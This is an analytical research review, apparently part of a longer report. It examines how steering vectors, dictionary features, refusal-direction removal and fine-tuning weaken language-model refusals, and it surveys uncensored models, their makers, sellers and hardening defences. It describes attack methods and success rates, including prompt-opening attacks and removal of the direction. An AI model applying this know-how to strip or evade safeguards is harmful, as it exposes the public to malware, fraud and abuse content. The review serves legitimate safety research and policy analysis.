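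The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from Goodfire's public dictionary and, for comparison, with 1,000 random directions that don't represent any particular concept. They kept the steering weak enough that the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by less than 1%. On average, the model answered 4.6% of the harmful requests with either kind of steering.

Individual features varied widely in their effect. Of the 1,000 features, 817 unlocked at least one request and 353 unlocked five or more, as did 387 of the random directions. The most effective feature unlocked 35 requests. Results also varied by subject, with Llama answering about 13% of the requests involving fraud but almost none of those for sexual content.

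Most of the worst features had labels about ordinary things like grammar and formatting, so nobody would identify them as dangerous from the labels. Testing each feature on a few harmful requests wouldn't reliably find them either, because a feature that unlocked a request in one category was often no more likely than average to unlock one in another.

### What the revised figures mean for dictionaries

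The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel*, from September 2025, reported higher compliance rates of 2% to 27% for random directions, and said that features added another 2 to 4 percentage points. The 2026 version, at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives 1% to 13% for random directions in its abstract and describes the harmful potential of features as "comparable" to that of random directions.

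This weakens the argument that dictionaries add risk. Anyone who can steer a model can generate a random direction, so a feature that weakens refusals no more than a random direction does gives a misuser nothing new. The refusals weaken because the activations are changed, and anyone with the weights can already change them.

Features may have a small advantage over random directions, though. The text of the revised paper still reports a test on a single harmful request in which features did 1 to 4 points better at the same layer and strength. In the broader test, which used all 100 requests, both averaged 4.6%. But the researchers applied the random directions at the middle layer and the features at a later one, and they had found that random directions work less well in late layers. Someone should repeat the broader test with both at the same layer, but even a four-point difference would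 be tiny compared with the effect of fine-tuning or removing the refusal direction.

Dictionaries could still add some risk indirectly, because a searchable list of labelled features gives people a reason to build steering into products, which random directions don't. If more people steer, more models will run with slightly weaker refusals, even if each labelled feature weakens them no more than a random direction would. Most of those people will never notice, because the effect only shows when someone makes a harmful request.

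### Overlap with the refusal direction

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in these side effects. They audited six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using vectors made the usual way, by subtracting average activations. The vectors represented traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. The researchers chose these traits because none is explicitly about refusing, though some are undesirable in themselves.

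Steering raised the compliance rate by as much as 57 points and lowered it by as much as 50, but the large changes mostly appeared when the researchers combined steering with a simple prompt attack. With plain harmful requests, the average change, up or down, was between 1.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the model. With one of the prompt attacks, it was 20.6 points for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but only 1.4 for the smallest.

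How far a vector pointed along or against the refusal direction predicted its effect on refusals, while its subject was a poor guide. For example, steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights made the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones, and steering towards self-awareness made them refuse less. Under one of the prompt attacks, overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model.

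The two-dimensional example from the discussion of the refusal direction shows how a harmless steering vector that overlaps with that direction could weaken safeguards. The refusal direction there was (0.6, 0.8), and the refused requests A and B had readings of 3.6 and 6.4 along it. Suppose the model refuses any request with a reading above 2, and a developer adds the vector (1, −3) only to make it write in a certain format. The vector's reading is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.8, so adding it lowers every request's reading by 1.8. The model now answers A, whose reading drops to 1.8, but still refuses B, whose reading drops to 4.6.

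Overlap with the refusal direction is a good warning sign but explains only a small part of the side effects. In the example, removing the overlap means adding back 1.8 times the refusal direction, which gives (2.08, −1.56). That vector has a reading of zero and leaves A and B where they were. When Li and colleagues removed the overlap from real vectors, however, the side effects shrank by only 15% to 25% in most models. They suggest that several directions contribute to refusal, or that later layers recreate the removed part.

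Korznikov and colleagues found even less support for the overlap explanation. The 30 features that made models comply with the most requests had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with the refusal direction. Random directions worked best in the early and middle layers, which the researchers take as a sign that steering disrupts the process that leads a model to refuse.

Both groups could be right about their own vectors. A sycophancy vector contrasts agreeable answers with less agreeable ones, so it isn't surprising that it partly opposes refusal. A random vector has no such connection to refusal, but adding it still changes the activations a lot, and any large enough change might disrupt whatever leads to a refusal. Nobody has yet tested the two kinds of vector side by side.

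### Vectors that developers add themselves

A developer may also steer a model before offering it to the public, in which case users can't control the steering and may not know about it. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might want. One reduces refusals of harmless requests, and the other makes the model write in JSON, a format that other software can read. They tested both on three older chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests.

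The vector against needless refusals raised Llama 3 8B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. This was a bad trade-off, because the model had refused only 2% of harmless requests without the vector. The result is not very surprising, since the researchers made the vector by contrasting refusals with compliant openings. That makes it close to a reversed refusal direction, even though all the requests they used were harmless.

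The JSON vector is a better test of whether harmless steering weakens safeguards by accident, because it has nothing to do with refusing. It raised Llama 2 7B's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, while the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 61% to 74%. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on ordinary public data, its rate of harmful replies rose somewhat more. The two studies used different requests and graders, but their results give no reason to think that harmless steering damages refusals more than harmless fine-tuning does.

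Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering weakens safeguards by changing the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually opens with an apology, and a model that opens some other way tends to go on to answer the request. A model steered towards JSON, for example, is more likely to open with a bracket. They found that steering changed the model's predictions most at the start of a reply and much less afterwards, which fits this explanation.

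They also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, about 60% of the steered harmful requests crossed into the harmless region. This evidence is weaker because the plotting method distorts distances.

Steering also made prompt attacks more effective. One automated attack succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2 model, and 95% and 89% of the time against the steered versions. An outside attacker can therefore benefit from steering without knowing about it, although this attack already succeeded on most requests without steering.

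Some side effects are helpful. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) studied a method that adds a vector for an unwanted trait while a model is being fine-tuned, then removes it afterwards. The vector is meant to supply the trait during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Three models fine-tuned on examples of hallucination (made-up facts) answered 61%, 72% and 91% of harmful requests when trained without the vector, and 22%, 4% and 6% when trained with the strongest vector. Much of that improvement probably came from preventing damage that the training data would otherwise have done.

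With a vector for sycophancy, the changes were smaller and varied by test. For one model, the rate of harmful answers stayed at 48% on one test, fell from 67% to 61% on another and rose from 42% to 59% on a third. General-knowledge scores hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only the model's abilities would have missed the changes in refusal. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences are unreliable.

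*SteeringSafety*, which covers 17 datasets and three small models, also found that severe damage depends on the combination of method, model and goal. A developer can't safely assume that a vector harmless in one model will be harmless in another.

### Repairing a vector

In August 2026, two members of the group behind the six-model audit published a remedy in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026). Their method searches for the direction that causes the damage instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. For each steering vector, it learns a direction whose removal restores refusals of harmful requests. Removing that direction must also leave the steering with nearly its original effect and must not make the model refuse harmless requests more often. The method then subtracts the direction from the steering vector and scales the vector back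 to its original length.

The table shows average compliance rates for vectors representing three traits, over plain harmful requests and six kinds of prompt attack.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed from vector | Repaired vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

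With the repaired vectors, both Qwen models were safer than they had been without steering, and Llama was less than a point worse. The repaired vectors also worked against three prompt attacks not used in training. Their intended effect was about 88% as strong as the original vectors' in the larger Qwen model and slightly stronger than the original in the other two models. They increased refusals of borderline but harmless requests by at most about four points compared with the originals.

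The limits were needed to prevent excessive refusals. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for one Llama vector, the compliance rate on harmful requests fell slightly further, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points.

Each repair takes 90 to 120 minutes on one powerful GPU. A company that ships one or two vectors could easily manage that, but a service that offers a whole dictionary would find it much harder. At 90 minutes each, repairing a dictionary of 32,000 features would take 48,000 GPU-hours, or more than five years on a single GPU. The main experiments used only vectors made by subtracting averages. It is still unknown whether the repair works for dictionary features, whose side effects seem to have less to do with the refusal direction.

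### Who gains from hosted steering

Someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguards has no reason to rely on this accidental weakening, because deliberate methods work far better. The repair can help people who want to keep the safeguards, but it doesn't stop anyone from removing them.

A customer of a hosted steering service, by contrast, can't edit the weights or fine-tune the model unless the service allows it, so their best alternative to steering is usually a prompt attack. Korznikov and colleagues tested steering on Goodfire's service, which let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B with labelled features. They chose a harmless-sounding feature that had already done well in their tests, applied it at the service's default strength, and got harmful answers to all five requests shown in the paper. Some answers began with a disclaimer and then complied. The answers got through despite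 the filters that Goodfire describes. Five selected examples can't show how often an ordinary customer would get harmful answers this way.

A customer who tries to weaken refusals could exceed these accidental rates, since the same study found that deliberate steering alone, without access to the weights, can affect a much wider range of requests.

Hosted steering of a model like Llama 3.1 8B makes a difference mainly for people who can't run an uncensored version or don't know that any exist, and a model that small can't help them with much.

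The gain would be larger if a company let customers freely steer a powerful closed model. They could not download the weights, and no uncensored copy would exist, so even a modest weakening of refusals could give them something they couldn't get elsewhere. The risk would come from letting outsiders change the activations. Withholding the dictionary would not remove that risk if customers could still supply their own vectors, because random directions weaken refusals too.

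The company could also filter answers, limit how strongly customers can steer the model, and close the accounts of people who keep asking for harmful things. Nobody has these defences once a model is on someone else's computer. Xiong and colleagues recommend treating each vector as a change to the product, and testing the steered model for safety before release and again whenever the vector or its strength changes. That is practical for a fixed set of vectors, but when customers can choose any feature at any strength, the company can't test every combination in advance and would have to rely on checking answers as the model produces them.

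## How are the uncensored models in circulation made?

Experiments can measure how well each method removes refusals, but people who strip models also choose methods based on cost, convenience and habit. The models they publish are therefore useful evidence of which methods they prefer. Since August 2024, anyone stripping an open-weight model could have tried fine-tuning, refusal-direction removal or, for a few popular models, a public sparse autoencoder. If sparse autoencoders had a real advantage, some of the models in circulation should show signs of their use.

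### Counting the models

The most detailed survey is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The researchers searched the site's model and dataset listings for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and reviewed everything 15 prolific makers had published. GPT-5 then sorted the resulting 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false positives.

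That left 12,360 repositories, or download pages. They consisted of 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges of several models and 178 datasets. Most of the copies are compressed versions that run on ordinary computers.

These figures are rough. They count pages, not distinct models, and nobody checked GPT-5's sorting or measured how often it was wrong. The keyword search also misses stripped models with innocent names and descriptions, unless their maker is one of the 15 whose pages the researchers read in full. The figures exclude models on other websites and models shared privately.

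*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) dealt with missing descriptions by tracing how models are related. If a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but lists a training dataset full of harmful answers, the model probably has none. The researchers trained a program to make this kind of inference, starting with 1,218 known uncensored models and 171 labelled datasets. It classed 11,598 of 17,104 models as uncensored. The researchers checked 84 of these at random and found that all 84 were uncensored, so probably fewer than 4% of the 11,598 were misclassified.

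That total is much higher than the number of originals in the 10a Labs survey, partly because Lin and colleagues counted copies and models that never had safeguards. The most popular model on their list, with more than 19 million downloads, is a base model from the French company Mistral. It had no safeguards to remove, so its popularity isn't evidence of how people remove refusals.

A third count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, they complied with 74% of unsafe requests, so "uncensored" often means only that a model refuses less.

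### The methods their makers use

10a Labs describes three methods: refusal-direction removal, fine-tuning and merging. Some makers fine-tune on harmful answers, and others use ordinary conversations with every refusal deleted. Merging blends an uncensored model with another, usually to improve an ability such as reasoning. Lin and colleagues name the same three methods, along with compression, and neither group lists sparse autoencoders.

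The absence of sparse autoencoders is informative because they were available for some of the models that people often strip of safeguards. Excluding entries whose base model 10a Labs couldn't identify, Meta's Llama family accounts for 52% of the survey's entries from Western developers, and Google's Gemma for 17%. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41% of all entries. Llama Scope had covered Llama 3.1 8B since 2024, and Gemma Scope had covered two small Gemma 2 models since the same year, so makers had well over a year to try them.

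The evidence is weaker for Alibaba's Qwen family, which makes up 80% of the identified entries of Chinese origin. Alibaba released its own dictionaries in May 2026, after the survey ended. A later survey could check whether anyone has used them to strip a model's safeguards.

The survey could also have missed some use of dictionaries. About 21% of the original models come with no information about how they were made, and another 17% are described as having had a refusal direction removed, but no software is named. A maker could pick a direction from a dictionary, build the change into the weights and describe the result only as uncensored. Someone who steers a model while it runs has no altered model to upload, so a survey of published models can't detect this. The survey is good evidence about the models people share, which matter most for unskilled users, but poor evidence about what skilled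 users do in private.

According to 10a Labs, people removing refusal directions before November 2025 typically relied on another kind of interpretability tool, an open-source library for reading and changing a model's activations. The library's users published an average of 3.5 uncensored models each, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned on data without refusals. Published interpretability software has therefore helped people make uncensored models, even if dictionaries have not. The library probably saved them some programming, but they could have managed without it, since any program that runs a model computes its activations.

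### What automation changed

In November 2025, people began uploading models made with a free program that automatically removes a model's refusal direction. Users of the program no longer needed to understand how a model works inside. The output of uncensored models changed immediately. Because the underlying finding had been public since 2024, this is close to a natural experiment on the effect of a tool.

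The table shows the average number of original uncensored models per month. 10a Labs gives the overall averages and the program's share of the output, and the other figures are calculated from those. The last row assumes the program's 54% share for early 2026 held for the whole period.

| Period | All originals | Made with the program | Other or unstated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to October 2025 | 89 | 0 | 89 |
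| November 2025 | 238 | 132 | 106 |
| November 2025 to early March 2026 | 338 | about 183 | about 155 |

The program's own output accounts for roughly three-quarters of the rise from 89 to 338. It may also account for some of the rest, because some models with no stated method may have come from it. But 89 is an average over 22 months, and output may have grown past it by the time November began. Some of the program's users would also have stripped models by other means if it hadn't existed.

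The number of makers rose from about 640 to more than 1,055, and the new ones were more likely to publish more than one model. About 49% of the program's users published only one, compared with 69% to 75% of people who fine-tuned, even though the program's users had had only a few months to publish a second.

But the number of uncensored models is a poor measure of how much easier misuse became. One maker used the program on models from 72 families in 79 days, and a person who wants an uncensored model needs only one good one. That person probably benefits mainly because someone strips the safeguards from new releases sooner, and from some releases that nobody would have bothered to fine-tune.

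In May 2026, the public radio station WNYC reported in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but had become much more accessible and popular in the preceding months.

Growth in the number of applications built on uncensored models, by contrast, began to accelerate in the middle of 2025, several months before the automated program appeared. 10a Labs searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found that developers were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025.

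10a Labs links this growth to easier distribution. A popular program for running models on one's own computer had built up a library of ready-to-use versions, some uncensored, which developers could easily add to an application. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention that program, while only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Open-weight models were also improving in 2025, and more people were building software with them. 10a Labs did not compare the uncensored applications with similar ones built on ordinary models, which it would have needed to do to separate these causes. Still, if applications multiplied while the supply of new uncensored models was fairly low, a shortage of such models can't have been holding developers back.

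Convenience also helps explain which models developers chose. A single family of mainly fine-tuned models powers 499 of the applications, or 30%. 10a Labs describes the method used to make only one edition, which combined fine-tuning with refusal-direction removal. It attributes the family's success mostly to the models being available by default in the program developers were already using. Few of those developers would have had reason to care how the maker had removed the refusals.

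### What people build with them

10a Labs started with 44,705 candidate projects on GitHub and narrowed them down to 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots make up 37% of these, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software make up 16% each. Another 92 applications are for sexual role-play or stories.

The researchers classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. The malicious category covers software designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, but also software for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include distasteful but legal material. Only nine applications were dedicated malware generators.

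Most of these projects seem to have attracted little interest. They average seven stars each, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, for a total of about 11,600. More than a third of those stars belong to a cluster of 109 applications, many of them built for Chinese-language chat. But a malicious program can do harm without being popular, and 110 of the projects connect to the messaging service Telegram, where people with no technical skill can use an uncensored model by sending it messages.

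Lin and colleagues also searched outside GitHub and found 52 web applications running on uncensored models, and 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. The main uses on the forums were erotic role-play, writing malicious code and help with hacking. One of the web applications reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children, a serious harm that requires no advanced ability from the model.

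On the forums, experienced members taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots sold there, and shared scripts for doing so. Because unskilled people can already get this help, it is harder to argue that a research tool matters because it lets them do something new.

Neither study measured how much harm the uncensored models caused, or how much of it ordinary models would have caused. Some of these applications would work with an unaltered model, since many open-weight models already answer a good share of harmful requests.

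### If nobody had found the refusal direction

Uncensored models would have remained available through fine-tuning even without Arditi and colleagues' result. One maker in the 10a Labs survey has been fine-tuning on data without refusals since January 2024, before that result was announced, and the model family used in the most applications is also mainly fine-tuned. Lin and colleagues' prominent examples of fine-tuned uncensored models include a 2023 model built on Llama 2.

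The supply would probably have been smaller, though. The automated program produced about 820 of the 3,471 originals, if its share stayed at 54%, and about 590 more have labels that mention refusal-direction removal without naming software. Together these are at least two-fifths of the total. Some of their makers would have fine-tuned instead, but others lacked the computer memory or the patience. People made some of the remaining originals with the older interpretability library, and many others have no stated method, so we can't tell how many of those would have existed either.

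A smaller supply might still have met users' needs. The survey found an average of 2.4 copies for every original, and developers concentrated on a few families that were easy to install. Most of the losses would have been among less popular models. Somebody might also have automated fine-tuning to the same degree, since Lin and colleagues found scripts on hosting sites that already automated much of the work of making uncensored models.

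The finding and the program also had separate effects. For well over a year after the finding became public, makers needed some knowledge of how models work to use it. Over the whole period before the program, output averaged 89 models a month, and it rose sharply once the program automated the work. This rise supports a guess by one of the refusal paper's supervisors that good software and tutorials had helped create the unexpected demand. 10a Labs doesn't give monthly totals for the spring and summer of 2024, so its figures don't show whether the finding alone also caused a rise.

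Nothing in these surveys suggests that making any of the uncensored models required the dictionaries that Google DeepMind and the Fudan group released.

### Hosting and takedowns

Hugging Face could reduce the supply by removing uncensored models, but its rules focus on a model's purpose. Its content policy forbids models designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press account of an investigation by the news site Transformer. In July 2026, Hugging Face still hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed.

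According to the same account, Hugging Face enforces the policy unevenly. In early October, it took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, after that version's maker had advertised it for offensive cyber operations. Other models by the same maker stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. If Hugging Face judges a model mainly by its description, a maker can avoid removal by describing the same weights more discreetly. Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that the company acted only when users complained.

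Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* describes confusion at the company and among AI researchers about whether to allow such models. Andrew Arditi, who led the work on the refusal direction, told the site that he felt "a bit torn". He would like people to be able to customise a model without stripping out all its safeguards, as a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no restrictions.

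Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the automated program, says that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will use it for harm. He says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The surveys support neither this claim nor the opposite one, that most users are criminals, because three-quarters of the applications are ambiguous and nobody knows who downloads the models.

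Critics accept that uncensored models have legitimate uses but doubt that these justify the risk. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, acknowledges that unrestricted models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but he sees an obvious danger in giving them away and wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting policy. Catherine Flick, a professor who studies the ethics of technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because makers lose all control of a model once they release it.

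In the surveys, the people who make original uncensored models and the people who repackage them are mostly different groups. Repackagers take whatever is publicly available or whatever users request. One maker's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies on other people's accounts, and those copies would remain if Hugging Face deleted the originals. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other platforms.

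Action against repackagers would have a wider effect, since three accounts produced 52% of all the copies. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 copies. 10a Labs says that copies of these still circulate but doesn't count them, so we can't tell how much the disappearance reduced the supply. Closing such accounts would also inconvenience people with no interest in uncensored models. Another of the three, for example, has published more than 26,000 models, and only about 6% of its conversions involve uncensored ones.

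### Companies that sell them

People who can't run a large model at home can now pay for access to an uncensored one. The best-known seller is Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported in September 2026 that the company's latest model was a version of GLM-5.3 with the refusals removed. The company used orthogonalization, which means changing the weights to remove the refusal direction.

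The trade began before that widely noticed launch. Abliteration's sales page, *AI refusal alternative for legitimate security, defense, and safety work*, dates from June 2026 or earlier. 10a Labs also describes an older service that commissioned an uncensored model from the maker of the most widely used family. Hobbyists made 73 copies of that model, and 77 GitHub projects use either it or the company's service. Commercial sellers and hobbyists therefore supply each other.

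Abliteration argues that mainstream models refuse too much legitimate work. Its sales page lists security testing, defence and content moderation, where staff have to handle material that a model would classify as harmful. The complaint has some basis, since many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 objected when it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Gizmodo. Abliteration lets customers set their own policies, limit usage and keep audit logs, and it told Gizmodo that its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm.

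Those limits leave out a great deal. In *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, Wright (2026) recounts a TechCrunch test in which the company's AI granted requests for password-stealing code and for help growing a dangerous pathogen. Customers control many of the protections on offer, and those with bad intentions have no reason to switch them on. In October the company advertised a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, with zero retention of inputs and outputs. If it keeps no such records, it will have difficulty investigating misuse.

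Critics object to the business as well as the technology. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it alarming that American companies sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a grey market of companies offering other developers' models with the safeguards removed. Wright criticises the timing of the cheaper model, which appeared the same week researchers disclosed two major flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Both security staff and attackers urgently needed capable models that week.

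Abliteration says its method leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anthropic's test of the same technique on GLM-5.3 partly supports this. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that the model's scores on three tests of refusal fell from about 90% to 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of capability. But Fafuła's simulated fund showed that a stripped model can make different decisions even on tasks that involve no refusal, so "unchanged" is too strong. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Wright argues that American fears about open models have at least as much to do with competition as with safety.

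A paid service of this kind further reduces the marginal uplift from public interpretability tools. The clearest remaining case for such uplift was a person who can't run an uncensored model and steers a small one on a website instead. That person can now pay to use a much more capable model that someone else has already stripped of safeguards, without learning what a feature is or how strongly to apply it.

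## Does the answer change for hardened or more capable models?

Published interpretability tools add little for most misusers because fine-tuning is cheap and other people have already stripped the safeguards from popular models. That could change if a developer released a model that resisted fine-tuning. Fewer stripped copies would appear, and an interpretability tool that still worked on the model would help misusers much more. If the model were also more capable, even a little extra help could do more harm.

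### How developers try to harden a model

Developers design tamper-resistant safeguards to survive attempts to alter a model after release. In a well-known method called TAR, the developer simulates a short harmful fine-tuning run during training, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that even the fine-tuned version tends to refuse.

Developers can use another method, SEAM, to make harmful fine-tuning backfire. Fine-tuning lowers a model's error on its training examples by moving the weights in small steps. The gradient is a list of numbers showing how fast the error rises as each weight increases, so each step goes the opposite way. If $\mathbf{g}_h$ is the gradient for harmful examples, $\mathbf{g}_b$ the gradient for ordinary tasks and $\eta$ the step size, one step of harmful fine-tuning changes the error on ordinary tasks by about

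$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\,(\mathbf{g}_h\cdot\mathbf{g}_b)$$

SEAM pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions, which makes this change positive. Suppose a model had only two weights, with $\mathbf{g}_h$ = (3, 4), $\mathbf{g}_b$ = (−3, −4) and $\eta$ = 0.01. Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives −25, so the step raises the error on ordinary tasks by 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. The misuser ends up with a model that refuses fewer requests but is also less capable.

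TAR and SEAM are both designed to stop attackers who train the model. Removing the refusal direction involves no training, so stopping it requires different defences. A developer can simulate the removal during training and teach the model to stay safe despite it, or add decoys that mislead attempts to compute the direction.

Safety-focused pretraining starts earlier, while the model is first learning from text. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested a recipe that drops unsafe text, rewrites some of it as educational or cautionary material, tags harmful passages and adds conversations that contain refusals. The hope is that this training will spread safety behavior widely through the model instead of concentrating it in one direction that someone can remove.

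Filtering hazardous training data is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous information, whereas the other defences are meant to keep it from outputting that information. If a developer leaves dangerous virology out of the training text, the model should have little of it to reveal even after its refusals are removed.

### Tests of models hardened against fine-tuning

Fine-tuning still strips safeguards from most models hardened against it. Hossain and colleagues tested five hardened models and found the clearest effect from a method called TAR, which lowered the worst harmfulness score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, against 45% for the ordinary version. The group then hardened three models itself, using seven defences, and none of the defences withstood full-strength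 fine-tuning while keeping the model useful.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used less training and few harmful examples. After careful tuning, one cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. According to an earlier review cited by Hossain and colleagues, papers on these defences often report resistance to thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best last only several hundred. The choice of attack may explain this gap.

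In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM in May 2026 against refusal-direction removal and a simple prompt attack that supplied the opening words of the model's reply. Neither method requires training. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers on three public sets of requests.

| Requests | Defence | No attack | Prompt attack | Direction removed | Both |
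|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

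According to the paper's abstract, the two methods raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. In the detailed results, that whole range comes from removing the refusal direction. The 16% is for a smaller Llama model with TAR. The prompt attack alone reached 3% to 27% on the protected Llama models, and the 27% was slightly below the rate without any attack.

The removal figures also overstate how well a single altered model would work. Kuo, Smith and Yadav made up to 96 altered versions of each model and counted a request as a success if any version answered it. When they picked a single version using separate requests, its success rates on the three sets were 58%, 84% and 8% with SEAM, and 6%, 30% and 40% with TAR. The paper also gives two different TAR results, 33% and 77%, in separate tables for what should be the same HarmBench test.

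Another set of runs compared removing the refusal direction with fine-tuning on the same Llama model. Without a defence, fine-tuning succeeded on 77% of requests and removal on 99%. With TAR, the figures were 50% and 83%. If fine-tuning is the best alternative, the refusal direction's uplift is 22 percentage points on the ordinary model and 33 on the hardened one, so making fine-tuning harder increased the direction's value.

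The true difference is probably smaller, because the comparison is between the best of many altered versions and what appears to be an ordinary fine-tuning run, whereas Hossain and colleagues tried dozens of variations and got much higher scores from a TAR model. The uplift also comes from the refusal direction, a finding that has been public since 2024, so a sparse autoencoder that only matched it on a hardened model would add nothing.

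### How much of this could prompts do?

Prompt attacks need no interpretability research, so whatever they achieve on a hardened model must be subtracted from the uplift credited to interpretability. In Kuo, Smith and Yadav's BeaverTails test, refusal-direction removal outperformed prompting by 67 points with SEAM and 17 with TAR. These gaps are probably too large, because the researchers used one fixed opening for every request and expect better-chosen ones to work more often. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, used a stronger prompt attack that combined malicious standing instructions with a supplied opening. It tested an ordinary Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters, a 1.7-billion-parameter model made with safety pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard like SEAM. Prompting and refusal-direction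 removal both substantially increased harmful answers.

On small hardened models, the prompt attack and removal of the refusal direction can also strengthen each other. With SEAM on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt attack succeeded on 20% of requests, removal on 41% and the combination on 80%. Someone who already knew the prompt attack would therefore gain 60 percentage points by adding removal, more than removal achieved alone. At 8 billion parameters, the combination did no better than removal alone on BeaverTails and worse on the other two sets. Different ways of removing refusals are mostly substitutes on ordinary models, but may not be on hardened ones.

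### Protecting the refusal direction

Kuo, Smith and Yadav also built a defence against removal that simulates the attack during training. On a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the defence cut removal's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model went from refusing no harmless requests to refusing 11% of them. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it cut removal's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning as effective as before. Adding TAR lowered fine-tuning's success rate to 43%, with removal's at 67%. Even with this combination, the best they tried, a misuser could still get answers to most requests.

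*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026), a review by Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, covers stronger results. It reports that one form of training against refusal removal cut the success rate of removal on Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. When a model was taught to give longer refusals, which spread the signal over more words, removal lowered its refusal rate by only 10 percentage points, compared with 70 to 80 for ordinary models. Decoy directions cut the success rate of an automated removal program from 88.7% to 18%. Another group assumes that people will remove the refusals, and trains the model so that the stripped version answers most hazardous requests with convincing falsehoods.

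These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which defence is best. Most also come from the people who proposed the defence, and outside tests of defences against fine-tuning have been much less favourable. One of the five protected models in Hossain and colleagues' study had been trained to resist refusal-direction removal, and the group still made it harmful. Someone who can't remove the refusal direction can fine-tune the model instead. Young adds that a newer removal method doesn't estimate a direction, so defences that disguise the direction may not stop it.

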